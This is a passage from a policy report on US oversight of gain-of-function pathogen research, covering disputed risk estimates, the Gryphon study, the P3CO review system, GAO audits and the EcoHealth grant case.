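At the top of each range, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. The chance of an infection accounts for a factor of 2,000, and the chance that it spreads accounts for 20,000. Three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, together account for a factor of 100,000. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured the effect of individual safety measures and that he was assuming the 10. He justified the quarantine figure by arguing that an adult normally meets about 100 people in five days, while a quarantined worker would expose one at most.

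Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called Fouchier's round numbers arbitrary. They also disputed his starting point. When an event has not happened in 2,044 laboratory-years, the usual statistical rule allows a true rate of up to three in 2,044, or 0.15 percent, which is only slightly below their own figure. They accused him of counting some protections twice, because many of the workers in the accident records had already had vaccines and prompt treatment. They used clinical data to put the reduction in infectiousness at a factor of 5 to 8, where Fouchier had used 100.

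The critics' best objection was that some accidents go unnoticed. Fouchier's factors can be multiplied together only if the safeguards fail independently, but a worker who doesn't know about an exposure gets neither drugs nor quarantine, so both safeguards fail at once. In recent accidents at the CDC, staff had sent dangerous material out of containment believing it was harmless, and the original laboratory's precautions could not protect the people who opened the package.

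Fouchier was right that a risk estimate should give a careful laboratory some credit, and his critics agreed, though they left it to impartial assessors to decide how much. *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (Klotz, 2015) also disputed his result. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, Fouchier (2015) objected that Klotz had not shown how to adjust the numbers for the safety measures in place. That objection is fair, but it doesn't make his figure of 33 billion years credible, because the chance that one of his assumptions is wrong is far greater than the risk he calculated.

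### What Gryphon found

Gryphon compared altered viruses with the natural strains they came from, and gain-of-function experiments with other ways of learning the same things. Casagrande (2016), who led the eight-month study, summarised it for the advisory board in January 2016 in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*.

To estimate the risk of accidents, the analysts mapped the chains of equipment failure and human error that could let a virus out. They then simulated the first infections in the surrounding community, with public health workers trying to contain them, and finally the spread around the world. They repeated the simulations with varying inputs, and filled gaps in the published data by interviewing laboratory staff, safety professionals and public health practitioners. The alterations that mattered differed from virus to virus:

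- With bird flu, only greater transmissibility between people raised the risk.
- With seasonal flu, greater transmissibility, a higher death rate and the ability to evade existing immunity all raised it, but only for strains that had not circulated recently.
- With the flu strains behind the 1918, 1957 and 1968 pandemics, the only significant change was resistance to antiviral drugs, and only in rich countries that stockpile the drugs.
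- With SARS and MERS, greater transmissibility raised it. SARS needed a modest increase and MERS a large one, but researchers at the time had no animal model in which to attempt either.

The worst case was a flu virus as contagious as a pandemic strain that also killed at least 5 percent of the people it infected. Such a virus would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain yet identified. Every other combination of traits ranked below the natural 1918 virus, which is weak reassurance because the 1918 flu killed tens of millions of people. Casagrande put the choice of comparator up for discussion at a National Academies meeting in February.

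These results weakened the case for much of the pause's wording. The pause covered any increase in harm to any mammal, but Gryphon found that most of the added danger came from a few changes, chiefly those that help a virus spread between people. The alterations added danger by making an accident's consequences worse, and almost none made an accident more likely.

The study gave theft and sabotage as much weight as accidents. A thief who secretly infected a member of the public would be much more likely to start an outbreak than an infected laboratory worker, whom colleagues would be monitoring. One such crime every 50 to 200 years would pose as much risk as all the accidents. Gryphon also asked whether published results could help someone planning an attack. It concluded that little of this risk remained for flu, because the methods were already in print, but that much remained for coronaviruses.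 Measuring risk this way has the odd effect that every dangerous publication lowers the measured risk of the next one.

### Missing data

Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, and he complained about the timetable. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) therefore covers only the chapter on accidents.

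The most damaging criticism came from Gryphon itself. NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident. But in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande explained that missing data had forced them to report only how risky experiments were relative to one another.

The largest gap in the data concerned human error, which the analysts considered the main source of risk. In one scenario, a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. The analysts found only one set of error measurements from biological laboratories, and the study they cited for it was about animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. For the rest, they used error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no central record of accidents and apparently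 no count of its high-containment laboratories.

Other researchers estimated an absolute risk anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) infers from Gryphon's report a yearly chance of 0.002 to 0.1 percent that an accident in US research causes a pandemic. The paper doubles this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four on the assumption that the United States does a quarter of the work. These two assumptions make the worldwide estimate, 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year, eight times the original.

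### The narrower category of 2016

Gryphon's ranking was still useful to the advisory board, because the board needed to decide which experiments deserved more scrutiny. The NSABB (2015) working group also considered existing policy, a separate ethical analysis and the views of interested parties.

In May 2016 the board proposed a new term, "gain-of-function research of concern". GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, describes it as the small subset of experiments that could produce a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen with the potential to cause a pandemic in humans. The board wanted additional federal oversight of these experiments, and its advice led to the P3CO rules of 2017.

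The category was much narrower than the pause in one respect, because the board required a virus to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, the combination Gryphon had ranked worst. An increase in either trait had been enough for the pause. Baric's MERS mice would have fallen outside the category. It was wider in another respect, because it was defined by the expected result rather than by a list of three virus groups, so it could include a pathogen that nobody had thought of in 2014.

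The drawback of the definition was uncertainty about which experiments qualified. Whoever applies it has to predict how a virus that does not yet exist would behave in people, and Gryphon had warned that nobody can convert results in ferrets into a rate of spread in human cities. Researchers who reviewed the field later made the same complaint about existing policies in Think Global Health, calling the criteria subjective and dependent on predicting results in advance.

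### The case for the experiments

Lipsitch and Inglesby had argued that the benefits should be compared with those of spending the same money elsewhere. Whatever research replaced the risky experiments would also bring unexpected discoveries, a benefit that supporters often cited. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, set a stricter test, taken from the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments, that research endangering human life must have benefits that outweigh the danger and that safer methods cannot provide.

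By that test, several kinds of gain-of-function research did well in Gryphon's study. Work to make coronaviruses infect laboratory animals and cause a human-like disease was critical for developing drugs and vaccines. Regulators needed research on how viruses might become resistant to a new drug. Flu strains that grow well were "uniquely critical" to producing enough vaccine. None of this requires a virus that spreads more easily between people. Drug resistance research carried risks as well as benefits, but for coronaviruses the most useful experiments were mostly not the most dangerous ones.

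Bird flu was the hard case because researchers wanted to study the dangerous change itself, greater transmissibility. The CDC has used genetic markers from the ferret studies in surveillance, and it sent teams to Cambodia after finding some of them in H5N1 samples there. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knew whether this had improved any decision, because the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes. The 2009 pandemic virus, which killed more than 100,000 people, lacked one of the changes that experts had treated as a warning sign.

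They also noticed that Fouchier's defence lowered the expected benefit of the research along with its risk. He had argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in humans. If only a quarter of the ferret viruses were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter of the original estimate, which might still be very high, but three out of four warnings based on those viruses would be false. Fouchier maintained that scientists could still learn about airborne spread in general from ferrets, which is reasonable, but this is a smaller benefit than predicting the next pandemic.

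Gryphon concluded that, in surveillance, other data contributed more to judging which animal flu viruses were dangerous, but that gain-of-function results were particularly helpful when a virus had just emerged. Lipsitch conceded in *Why Do Exceptionally Dangerous Gain-of-Function Experiments in Influenza?* that only these experiments could answer certain questions, but he considered those questions narrow. He argued that safer methods had already produced findings similar to nearly all those that supporters cited.

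### A decade of results

Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*, an investigation from December 2024, found scientists still divided over the ferret studies. Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, said the exact mutations mattered less than their effects on the virus. The two laboratories had found different changes, but all the relevant ones were in the same surface protein. Researchers now check that protein in new H5N1 viruses and prioritize those with the changes for vaccine development. Lipsitch said the work had provided nothing new that anyone could use to develop countermeasures. They could both be right, since prioritizing viruses better is a benefit even if it has not yet produced a vaccine.

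Sutton's own work shows how refusing an experiment can leave a question about a dangerous virus unanswered. H7N9 bird flu had infected nearly 1,600 people and killed about 600 by late 2017. In 2018 he proposed to test whether certain mutations would help the virus spread between ferrets. After three years of review, officials allowed him to use only a weakened strain, in dishes instead of animals. He still does not know whether the mutations make the virus transmissible. But human cases had already died out after China vaccinated its chickens, a measure that did not depend on his experiment.

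Michael Imperiale, the former NSABB member who had criticised the pause's wording, told Undark that researchers should ask whether they need such an experiment. He said its rarity suggests the answer is usually no. For H5N1, he suggested, governments could stockpile vaccines instead.

GAO reached a similarly mixed result in 2026 after reading 11 publications and a set of biosecurity reports and interviewing eight experts. Seven said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. The split is hard to interpret because GAO used a much wider definition of the research than the advisory board did. GAO's definition included work on vaccines designed to spread among wild animals, such as an Ebola vaccine project that did not make Ebola more likely to reach people. An expert could credit that kind of research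 with a vaccine and still think the ferret studies had produced no vaccines or treatments.

The review described in Think Global Health shows how much the definition of gain-of-function research matters. It covered about 7,000 publications from two decades and found that most of the gain-of-function work did not involve the highest-risk pathogens or the animals most likely to pass an infection to people. The review included loss-of-function studies, in which scientists remove a trait. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues explain in *Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* that the two methods are interconnected. The review's findings support leaving most of the field unrestricted, but they don't show whether the few most dangerous experiments are worth doing.

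### How much risk is acceptable

The deliberation gave the government good reason to treat a MERS mouse differently from a transmissible bird flu, and it exposed the guesses behind Fouchier's number. It could not establish the absolute level of risk, and more calculation with the same records would not have helped. Klotz (2019) later estimated the chance that, over five years, at least one virus would escape into the community from the 14 or more organisations that had made airborne bird flu. The estimate was 16 to 21 percent based on reports to one federal programme, and 68 to 87 percent based on NIH incident reports.

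Better records would narrow that gap, but the government would still have to decide what level of risk to accept. Ritterson and Casagrande said their lack of absolute numbers had left this question open and distracted from the policy debate. Such numbers would have made the choice clearer, but two people could agree that the yearly chance of a pandemic was one in 10,000 and still disagree about whether better flu surveillance justified it. Disagreement would be more likely if only one of them worked in the laboratory.

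Ritterson and Casagrande wanted the government to start with accident reports, as aviation had done. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a system for reporting errors without blame. The accident rate has since fallen to about a third of its early-1970s level, though the reports are only one possible reason. For biology, they proposed spending $5 million a year on safety research and tracking, about a thousandth of NIAID's budget.

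The advisory board recommended a national database of laboratory accidents and near misses, but the White House left it out of its January 2017 guidance. GAO has separately urged the government to make a single body responsible for working out the combined risk from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. By December 2025 the government had not done so.

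## 2017 to 2023: a review process that examined four projects

On 19 December 2017, the day the funding pause ended, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a review system called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). Researchers could again apply for funding to make dangerous viruses more dangerous, but a separate group was supposed to review the riskiest proposals first. By the end of 2024, that group had reviewed four projects, two of them left over from the pause.

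### What the rule covered

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) defined an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen in two stages. A potential pandemic pathogen had to be both "likely highly transmissible", spreading widely and uncontrollably among people, and "likely highly virulent", causing significant illness or death. It counted as enhanced if it resulted from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence, so a virus found in nature did not qualify, however dangerous it was.

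Under this wording, the rule covered an experiment if the altered virus would probably meet both conditions, even if the starting virus was mild. Officials did not always read it that way. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit of the system by Congress's audit office, GAO, described the rule as covering pathogens that "already have the likely potential" to cause widespread disease. NIH officials told GAO that one grant for work on bat coronaviruses fell outside the rule, partly because nobody had shown that those viruses infected people and partly because NIH did not expect the experiments to make them more dangerous to humans. The first reason would exempt an experiment because of its starting virus, regardless of what it was likely to produce.

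The framework exempted surveillance and the development and production of vaccines, even if the work made a pathogen more transmissible or virulent. Surveillance included collecting and sequencing samples, and vaccine work included making strains that grow quickly. These exemptions protected work that Gryphon had found valuable, but they depended on the purpose of an experiment, so the framework could cover an altered virus in one laboratory and exempt the same virus in another.

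### From application to grant

A proposal that met the definition was supposed to go through five steps:

1. Independent experts judged whether the science was sound, as they would for any grant.
2. The funding agency decided whether the research was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. At NIAID, a program officer (an official who manages grants) picked out possible cases and an institute committee decided on them.
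3. If the answer was yes, the agency referred the proposal to the department, with an analysis of risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks.
4. A review group drawn from several disciplines assessed the proposal. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), a part of HHS that is separate from NIH, coordinated this group.
5. The group made a recommendation. The funding agency then took the final decision, set any conditions and reported the outcome to HHS and the White House science office.

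The group applied eight criteria. The science had to be sound, the pathogen had to have a credible chance of causing a future human pandemic, the benefits had to justify the risks, and there had to be no safer method that would work as well. The laboratory had to be able to do the work safely and respond quickly to accidents. The remaining criteria concerned responsible publication, continuing oversight and ethics. If a proposal failed any of the eight, the group was to call it unacceptable for funding. The group could also approve a proposal on condition that the researchers changed certain experiments or added safety measures.

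The recommendation did not bind the agency. The department could block a project under the 2013 framework for H5N1 research, which P3CO replaced. HHS officials told GAO that, while the White House was drafting its 2017 guidance, the National Security Council decided that only a funding agency could award money or attach conditions to it. According to Infection Control Today, the *Washington Post* reported that Fauci and Collins had tried to undercut the reviewers' authority, and both men denied weakening oversight. The lack of a veto made no difference in the cases GAO could check, because the conditions NIAID placed on two awards matched the reviewers' recommendations.

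### The four projects

HHS publishes the outcomes in ASPR's *Research Reviews*.

| Project | Referred | Reviewers' conclusion, according to ASPR | What became of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released it in 2019; support has since ended |
| Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released it in 2019; support ended in August 2020 |
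| Work within a network of influenza research centres | 2019 | Enhancement work not acceptable as proposed | NIAID paid only for the other work, until March 2021 |
| Undisclosed | 2024 | Enhancement work not acceptable as proposed | NIAID funded no part of it |

The first two projects had passed scientific review in 2013. When the pause began, NIAID redirected their money to other research within the same awards. The reviewers later concluded that no safer method would answer the same questions equally well. HHS did not announce the approvals, and outsiders learned of them from press reports in early 2019.

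ASPR and GAO give conflicting accounts of the third project. ASPR says that the reviewers found the enhancement work unacceptable as proposed and that NIAID recommended removing it. GAO reported in 2023 that the reviewers had found the proposal acceptable with further safety measures, and that NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to other methods.

A *New York Times* investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald in 2023, identified the third project as that of Troy Sutton, the Penn State virologist who wanted to test H7N9 mutations in ferrets. Sutton recalled that in February 2020 the reviewers were satisfied but wanted a few clarifications. That summer, he said, an NIH official told him by phone that the agency would not pay for the ferret studies and mentioned the controversy in the news over such work. Emily Erbelding, an NIH official, said that the agency had needed to do more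 reviews and that Sutton's revised application arrived near the busy end of the financial year.

By ASPR's account, the review group stopped a risky experiment. But if GAO and Sutton are right, the group cleared the experiment and the funding agency refused it, perhaps for political reasons, so the group had not rejected any project by the end of 2023. ASPR called the two earlier projects "acceptable with changes", which suggests that "not acceptable as proposed" meant something different, though the two phrases might mean the same thing.

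Even less is known about the fourth project. An earlier version of ASPR's list, *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, described it as mainly enhancement work. HHS withholds the proposal because nobody funded it, so outsiders cannot judge whether the refusal was right.

### From hundreds of projects to four

Four projects reached the P3CO reviewers between roughly December 2017 and June 2024. All four came from NIAID, which is one of NIH's 27 institutes and centres and issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year. The CDC had received no requests to fund such work by September 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration had not funded any. NIH officials told GAO, for a report published in 2026, that from December 2017 to June 2024 NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 agents on the DURC list.

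Dividing four by the number of DURC-listed projects does not give a referral rate, because the DURC list and the P3CO definition covered different research. An anthrax project counted among the 200 to 300 even if it did not enhance the pathogen, while a project on a seasonal flu strain could meet the P3CO definition without being counted, because seasonal flu was not on the list. NIH also warned that the yearly figures cannot be added together, since a five-year project would be counted five times.

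The most useful data would come from the steps in between, including how many proposals NIAID's program officers picked out, how many the committee considered, and why it cleared the rest. GAO found that HHS agencies sent the White House some figures on dual-use projects but did not publish them.

A researcher whose proposal needed departmental review could go ahead with the review, change or remove the work in question, or submit a new proposal. Only the first choice led to a referral, so the count of four excludes any dangerous experiment that a researcher dropped after talking to NIAID. It also excludes any that NIAID wrongly cleared.

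### The 2023 audit

Congress had asked for GAO's audit in its coronavirus relief law of 2020. Between September 2021 and January 2023 the auditors compared P3CO with five standards they had developed for nuclear safety and other fields where accidents are rare but can do great harm. By these standards, a good overseer can review everything it needs to, is open about its work, has enough expertise, is independent of those it oversees and can enforce its decisions. The auditors read the files of the two funded flu awards, interviewed officials and consulted ten outside experts, including an organisation of biosafety officers.

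GAO found shortcomings in openness and in the review group's ability to review research. The group could examine only projects that an agency referred to it, and HHS had never explained how likely a result had to be to count as "reasonably anticipated". One expert said some people would take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". The framework pointed readers to examples in the NSABB's 2016 report, but GAO found that those examples only repeated the definition.

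HHS and CDC officials agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials said the criteria were already well defined, although NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to err on the side of inclusion. GAO reasonably took this guidance as a sign that the rule was unclear. If staff followed it, the guidance is also some evidence against the idea that NIAID tried to refer as few projects as possible.

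P3CO covered only applications for HHS funding, but GAO also looked at research funded from other sources. White House officials said they had aimed the policy at federal funding because they understood that it paid for most of this research, but they could not tell GAO how much was privately funded. Federal rules on possessing and transferring listed pathogens applied to private laboratories, but HHS might not know about a private laboratory working with unlisted pathogens.

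SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, was not on that list. CDC officials said that adding it would have slowed testing and the development of treatments, and the law allowed emergency exemptions for at most 60 days. In November 2021 the CDC added certain hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the earlier SARS virus, after an official at a research institution voluntarily told it about planned work that could enhance SARS-CoV-2.

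GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and publish non-sensitive information about the reviewers and how they applied the criteria. It also asked the CDC to assess the risk from the 60-day limit and seek new legal powers if necessary. HHS agreed with the CDC recommendation but neither agreed nor disagreed with the other two, saying that the NSABB's continuing work would inform its decisions. According to GAO, HHS had carried out neither by December 2025.

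### Secrecy, conflicts of interest and staff

HHS did not publish the reviewers' names or qualifications. The group's chair said this was to protect them, and officials told GAO that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. GAO learned that the group consisted of HHS officials, including some from the CDC programme for listed pathogens, but it could not determine whether they had the full range of expertise.

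Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, had wanted HHS to publish its assessment of risks and benefits, including any dissent, before it released money for an experiment. They argued that ordinary grant reviews are confidential because the worst outcome is money spent on the wrong project, but that here the public bears the risk of a pandemic, so its safety should outweigh a researcher's interest in keeping plans private. When GAO made a similar criticism, HHS replied that confidentiality protected intellectual property, and NIH said it allowed frank discussion. The threats are a good reason to withhold names, but they don't explain why HHS withheld its reasoning on the two projects it approved.

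Inglesby and Lipsitch also wanted most reviewers to come from outside the funding agency and its parent department, HHS, but the review group was made up of HHS officials. The two also proposed that the NIH director or the health secretary personally sign each approval, since it was unclear how senior the deciding official was.

The conflict of interest was greater at the referral step, where NIAID decided whether outsiders would review a project it was considering funding. White House guidance advised agencies to give oversight to offices that did not report to the head of the body proposing to fund the work. ASPR's group met that condition, but it is harder to see how a committee inside NIAID did. GAO nevertheless reported no shortcoming on independence, after officials described the internal committees as independent. According to Undark, a Senate committee approved a bill in September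 2024 that would have gone further by moving the power to fund gain-of-function research from NIH to a panel appointed by the president.

There is less evidence about whether NIH had enough staff to do the screening well. According to GAO, program officers, who made the first check for P3CO, are also among the main staff who make sure researchers follow the terms of their awards. Erbelding said a rise in virology proposals during the pandemic might have made reviews seem slower. One scientist told the *New York Times* that his proposal had waited more than a year because it might count as gain-of-function research. He wanted to add a mutation already circulating in people to a weakened coronavirus. Delays like this suggest too few staff or unclear rules, but they do not show that overworked officials missed dangerous projects.

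### The advisory board asks for a wider net

In January 2020, HHS had first asked the NSABB to examine the policies, but the pandemic interrupted the work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* (2023). NIH renewed the request in February 2022. On 27 January 2023, nine days after GAO's report, the board voted unanimously for 13 recommendations, which NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023) set out. The final version went to the health secretary that March.

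The board now thought the P3CO definition, which followed its own 2016 advice, was too narrow. It proposed replacing "highly" with "moderately or highly", and letting either transmissibility or virulence suffice if the pathogen was also likely to pose a severe threat to public health, health systems or national security. NSABB's *Preliminary Draft Findings & Recommendations* (2022) had explained that the old test missed pathogens that were not highly virulent but could still do great harm by spreading uncontrollably.

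The board also wanted to:

- end the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work, with a fast review for urgent cases;
- apply the DURC rules to any human, animal or plant pathogen, instead of 15 listed agents, if an experiment was likely to have one of the seven effects;
- bring privately funded research in the United States under equivalent oversight;
- combine P3CO and the DURC rules in one system.

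Several virologists objected at the meeting. Seema Lakdawala said that it was difficult to predict how a virus would spread among people, and that more regulation would hamper surveillance of H5N1. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought the wider scope would slow or stop necessary work. One board member, Mark Denison, also worried that the draft was too broad and had no quick way to release harmless experiments from review. Inglesby welcomed the new definition and said the rules should cover private funding and every federal agency.

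To address fears of delay, the board proposed that researchers make the first assessment. They would identify work likely to have one of the seven effects, their institutions would check it, and only some of it would go on to the government. This would add self-classification to a system in which the funding agency had done the sorting. Rachel Levinson, a board member, argued that the change would speed up reviews even though they covered more research. Alex John London, an ethicist on the board, had reservations about giving institutions so much of the work, because an accident would affect more than the local area. Others warned that institutions would need money and training to do it.

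### Three explanations for the low number

Defenders of P3CO can argue that it was meant to cover very few projects. The advisory board had designed the category in 2016 for a small subset of experiments, and perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world did such work. The funding pause had used a much looser test and affected only 21 projects. P3CO's stricter test should cover fewer, although, unlike the pause, it was not limited to flu, SARS and MERS. The virologist Felicia Goodrum told the board in 2023 that existing oversight was highly effective.

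Critics can reply that the department could not know about projects that were never referred to it. The rule was vague, the referring agency had an interest in the outcome, and only two of the four projects were new proposals rather than projects held over from the pause. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University complained of "lapses in oversight" in NSABB's *Written Public Comments* (2022). Critics also point to individual projects that they believe should have been reviewed.

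A third possibility is that scientists stopped proposing the work. Anice Lowen, a flu researcher at Emory University, told the *New York Times* that colleagues were backing away from some research because they expected delays and paperwork. Sutton said he had stopped "dreaming up those kinds of experiments". If this was common, P3CO restricted far more research than it reviewed. But the restriction would have depended on each scientist's patience and fear of controversy as well as on the danger of the experiment.

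All three explanations are consistent with only four projects having been reviewed. An independent panel could help distinguish them by applying one fixed meaning of "reasonably anticipated" to funded and unfunded applications from NIAID's files, without knowing what NIAID had decided. If the panel found almost none that should have gone to review, the category was narrow, and if it found dozens, NIAID had failed to refer them.

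The panel would have to concentrate on flu and coronavirus experiments or read many files. If one application in 200 qualified, a random sample of 100 would have about a 60 percent chance of containing none. NIAID's records of proposals before and after its committee discussed them would show how often researchers removed dangerous work. A fall in the number of proposals for dangerous work after 2017 would suggest deterrence, though the politics of the pandemic would make the cause hard to isolate. Published results would be weaker evidence, because an experiment can make a virus more dangerous even when nobody could reasonably have anticipated it.

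GAO's audits did not include this kind of test. In 2023, its staff read the files of the two funded awards and of one grant that NIH had kept out of review. For the 2026 report, they examined the agencies' written procedures but did not check whether the agencies followed them.

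## 2014 to 2024: disputed cases of compliance and circumvention

Three disputed projects left more records than the four that P3CO's reviewers examined, although none of the three reached those reviewers. The best documented is a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that shared the money with a laboratory in Wuhan. Investigators have reconstructed the grant's history from letters, award notices and login records.

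### The EcoHealth grant

EcoHealth studied diseases that pass from wildlife to people. In May 2014, five months before the funding pause, NIAID awarded it a five-year grant to study the risk from bat coronaviruses, with EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, as lead scientist. The Wuhan Institute of Virology did some of the experiments and was paid through EcoHealth. EcoHealth, not NIH, therefore had to make sure the institute followed the terms of the grant, according to *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an HHS Office of Inspector General audit of three NIH grants to EcoHealth.

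In May 2016 EcoHealth sent NIAID a progress report on a project involving hybrid coronaviruses, which combine parts of different viruses. NIAID staff noticed that some of the work might fall under the pause, which covered work "reasonably anticipated" to make such viruses more dangerous in mammals. NIAID gave EcoHealth 15 days to say whether its work met that test.

EcoHealth replied after 11 days that the hybrids were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease. It offered to stop and tell NIAID at once if a hybrid exceeded certain growth benchmarks or grew more efficiently in human airway cells. In July NIAID decided that the pause did not apply but adopted part of the offer. Its condition did not mention airway cells, but it required EcoHealth to stop all experiments with any hybrid that grew more than ten times (one log) better than its parent strain and to send NIAID the data.

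NIAID had raised the question and made the decision, but it relied on a prediction from the people who wanted to do the work. The growth condition was a sensible precaution in case they were wrong, because it depended on how a virus actually grew rather than on a prediction. It could work only if NIAID and EcoHealth agreed on how to measure growth and EcoHealth reported a breach promptly.

Some of the hybrids may already have existed when NIAID ruled. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by an advocacy group that draws on released emails, dates the construction of two of them to September 2015, nine months before EcoHealth told NIH. Under NIAID's reading of the pause, this broke no rule. But if the work had been forbidden, NIAID would have found out too late to prevent it.

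### A condition that kept changing

The wording of the growth condition changed from one award notice to the next.

| Award notice | What EcoHealth had to do |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Stop experiments with any hybrid that grew over ten times better than its parent strain, and send NIAID the data |
| May 2017 | No growth condition |
| June 2018 | Notify NIAID "immediately" if a virus grew over ten times better than wild-type strains; further work might need P3CO review |
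| July 2019 (renewal) | No growth condition |

HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2024) called the 2017 omission inadvertent and held that the condition had applied from 2016 until the original grant ended in May 2019. NIAID deliberately left the condition out of the 2019 renewal because it had decided that P3CO did not cover the new work.

The 2018 version was weaker in one way, since EcoHealth no longer had to stop, only to report. It also changed the comparison from the parent strain to wild-type (naturally occurring) strains. Whether a virus counts as enhanced can depend on which virus it is compared with, and the Boston University dispute was later partly about this question.

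### The report that came two years late

EcoHealth's report on the grant's fifth year, which ended in May 2019, was due that September. EcoHealth started a draft in NIH's online system in July 2019 but didn't submit the report until 3 August 2021, eleven days after NIH asked for it. The report described an experiment in which some hybrid viruses killed more of the infected mice and showed more than a tenfold increase in viral activity. NIH concluded that EcoHealth should have reported these results immediately.

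EcoHealth replied that it had already reported the experiment in its fourth-year report, which it emailed to NIH in April 2018 and discussed by phone that July. It also disputed that the virus had shown enhanced growth. It argued that virologists normally measure growth by counting infectious viruses, but the laboratory had counted copies of genetic material, which include those from dead viruses. The difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment, the laboratory had used few mice, and nobody had repeated the test.

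The argument about measurement is reasonable, since the condition did not say how to measure growth. But the condition was meant to let NIAID judge such results, and NIAID could not judge a result it had not noticed. The inspector general took no position on the science. The auditors agreed with NIH that an annual report was not immediate notification, but found that NIH had never explained how or when EcoHealth should give notice.

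EcoHealth also objected that its amended award notice did not contain the phrase "immediately notify". This defence is weak, because the 2018 notice required it to notify NIAID immediately. The 2016 version lacks the word "immediately", but it went further and required EcoHealth to stop the experiments.

It is still unclear whether the two annual reports described the same experiment. NIH told the inspector general that it could not determine this, although HHS later wrote that NIH's experts thought the experiments were more likely than not different. Democratic staff on the House subcommittee investigating the pandemic concluded that both reports arguably showed more than tenfold growth. If they were right, NIH had received a warning in April 2018 and missed it. That July, NIAID reviewed the grant again and decided that P3CO did not apply.

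The original laboratory notebooks might have settled the matter. NIH requested them in November 2021 and again in January 2022. EcoHealth did not have copies, so it forwarded the requests to the Wuhan institute and received no reply. It pointed out that NIH had ordered it to stop funding the institute 18 months before the first request, and that relations between the two governments had since collapsed. This explains why EcoHealth could not get the notebooks in 2021, but not why it had no copies from earlier years, even though its staff had met the institute's scientists in person at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019.

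EcoHealth's explanation for the late report is less convincing. It said that NIH's system had locked it out after the grant was renewed. NIH checked the logs and found no lockout, and found that EcoHealth had used the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021. In an October 2021 email, Daszak gave a different reason, writing that once NIH had renewed the grant, "we assumed we didn't need to" file. That would have been an understandable mistake, but the report was still due. Lauer (2021), writing for NIH, explained that after a renewal the agency treats this interim report as the annual report for the final year.

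NIH was supposed to follow up within 30 days of a missed deadline, but it took nearly two years. During that time it awarded EcoHealth two new grants, which totaled $4.2 million by 2021.

### Audit, suspension and debarment

In an audit published in January 2023, the inspector general found that NIH had "missed opportunities" to monitor the research, and that EcoHealth had filed a report late and failed to obtain records from Wuhan. The auditors also disallowed $89,171 in spending, about 1 percent of the money awarded. EcoHealth repaid the disallowed amount but disputed some of the items. The auditors also found that NIH had mishandled its attempt to cancel the coronavirus grant in April 2020 by giving a reason the regulations did not allow and not telling EcoHealth how to appeal.

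NIH had not sent any of the three grants to the department for P3CO review. The auditors did not judge whether it should have, but they described how NIAID staff handled one application in 2020. The staff noticed a reference to possible enhanced pathogens, asked EcoHealth about it and decided that the work did not qualify. They did not send the application to NIAID's own review committee, although they had been instructed to err on the side of inclusion. They did add a condition requiring EcoHealth to stop work and notify NIAID if certain results occurred. The staff thus settled a doubtful case without referring it, though one application cannot explain why P3CO reviewed so few projects.

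The auditors recommended that NIH define "immediate notification", and NIH promised to act within 90 days. The HHS Office of Inspector General's website still lists the recommendation as open.

In September 2023, HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years after the institute failed to respond to the charges. HHS suspended EcoHealth in May 2024. In January 2025, HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) debarred EcoHealth from federal grants and contracts for five years. EcoHealth had dismissed Daszak earlier that month, offered to accept an independent monitor and promised to do no more research with recombinant viruses. The deciding official wrote that the changes "came too late" to be believed. HHS brought a separate case against Daszak.

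The debarment came more than five years after the end of the grant year in dispute. HHS based it on late reporting, missing records and misleading statements. HHS left in place NIAID's decision that the pause did not apply, and its case for debarment did not depend on where COVID-19 came from.

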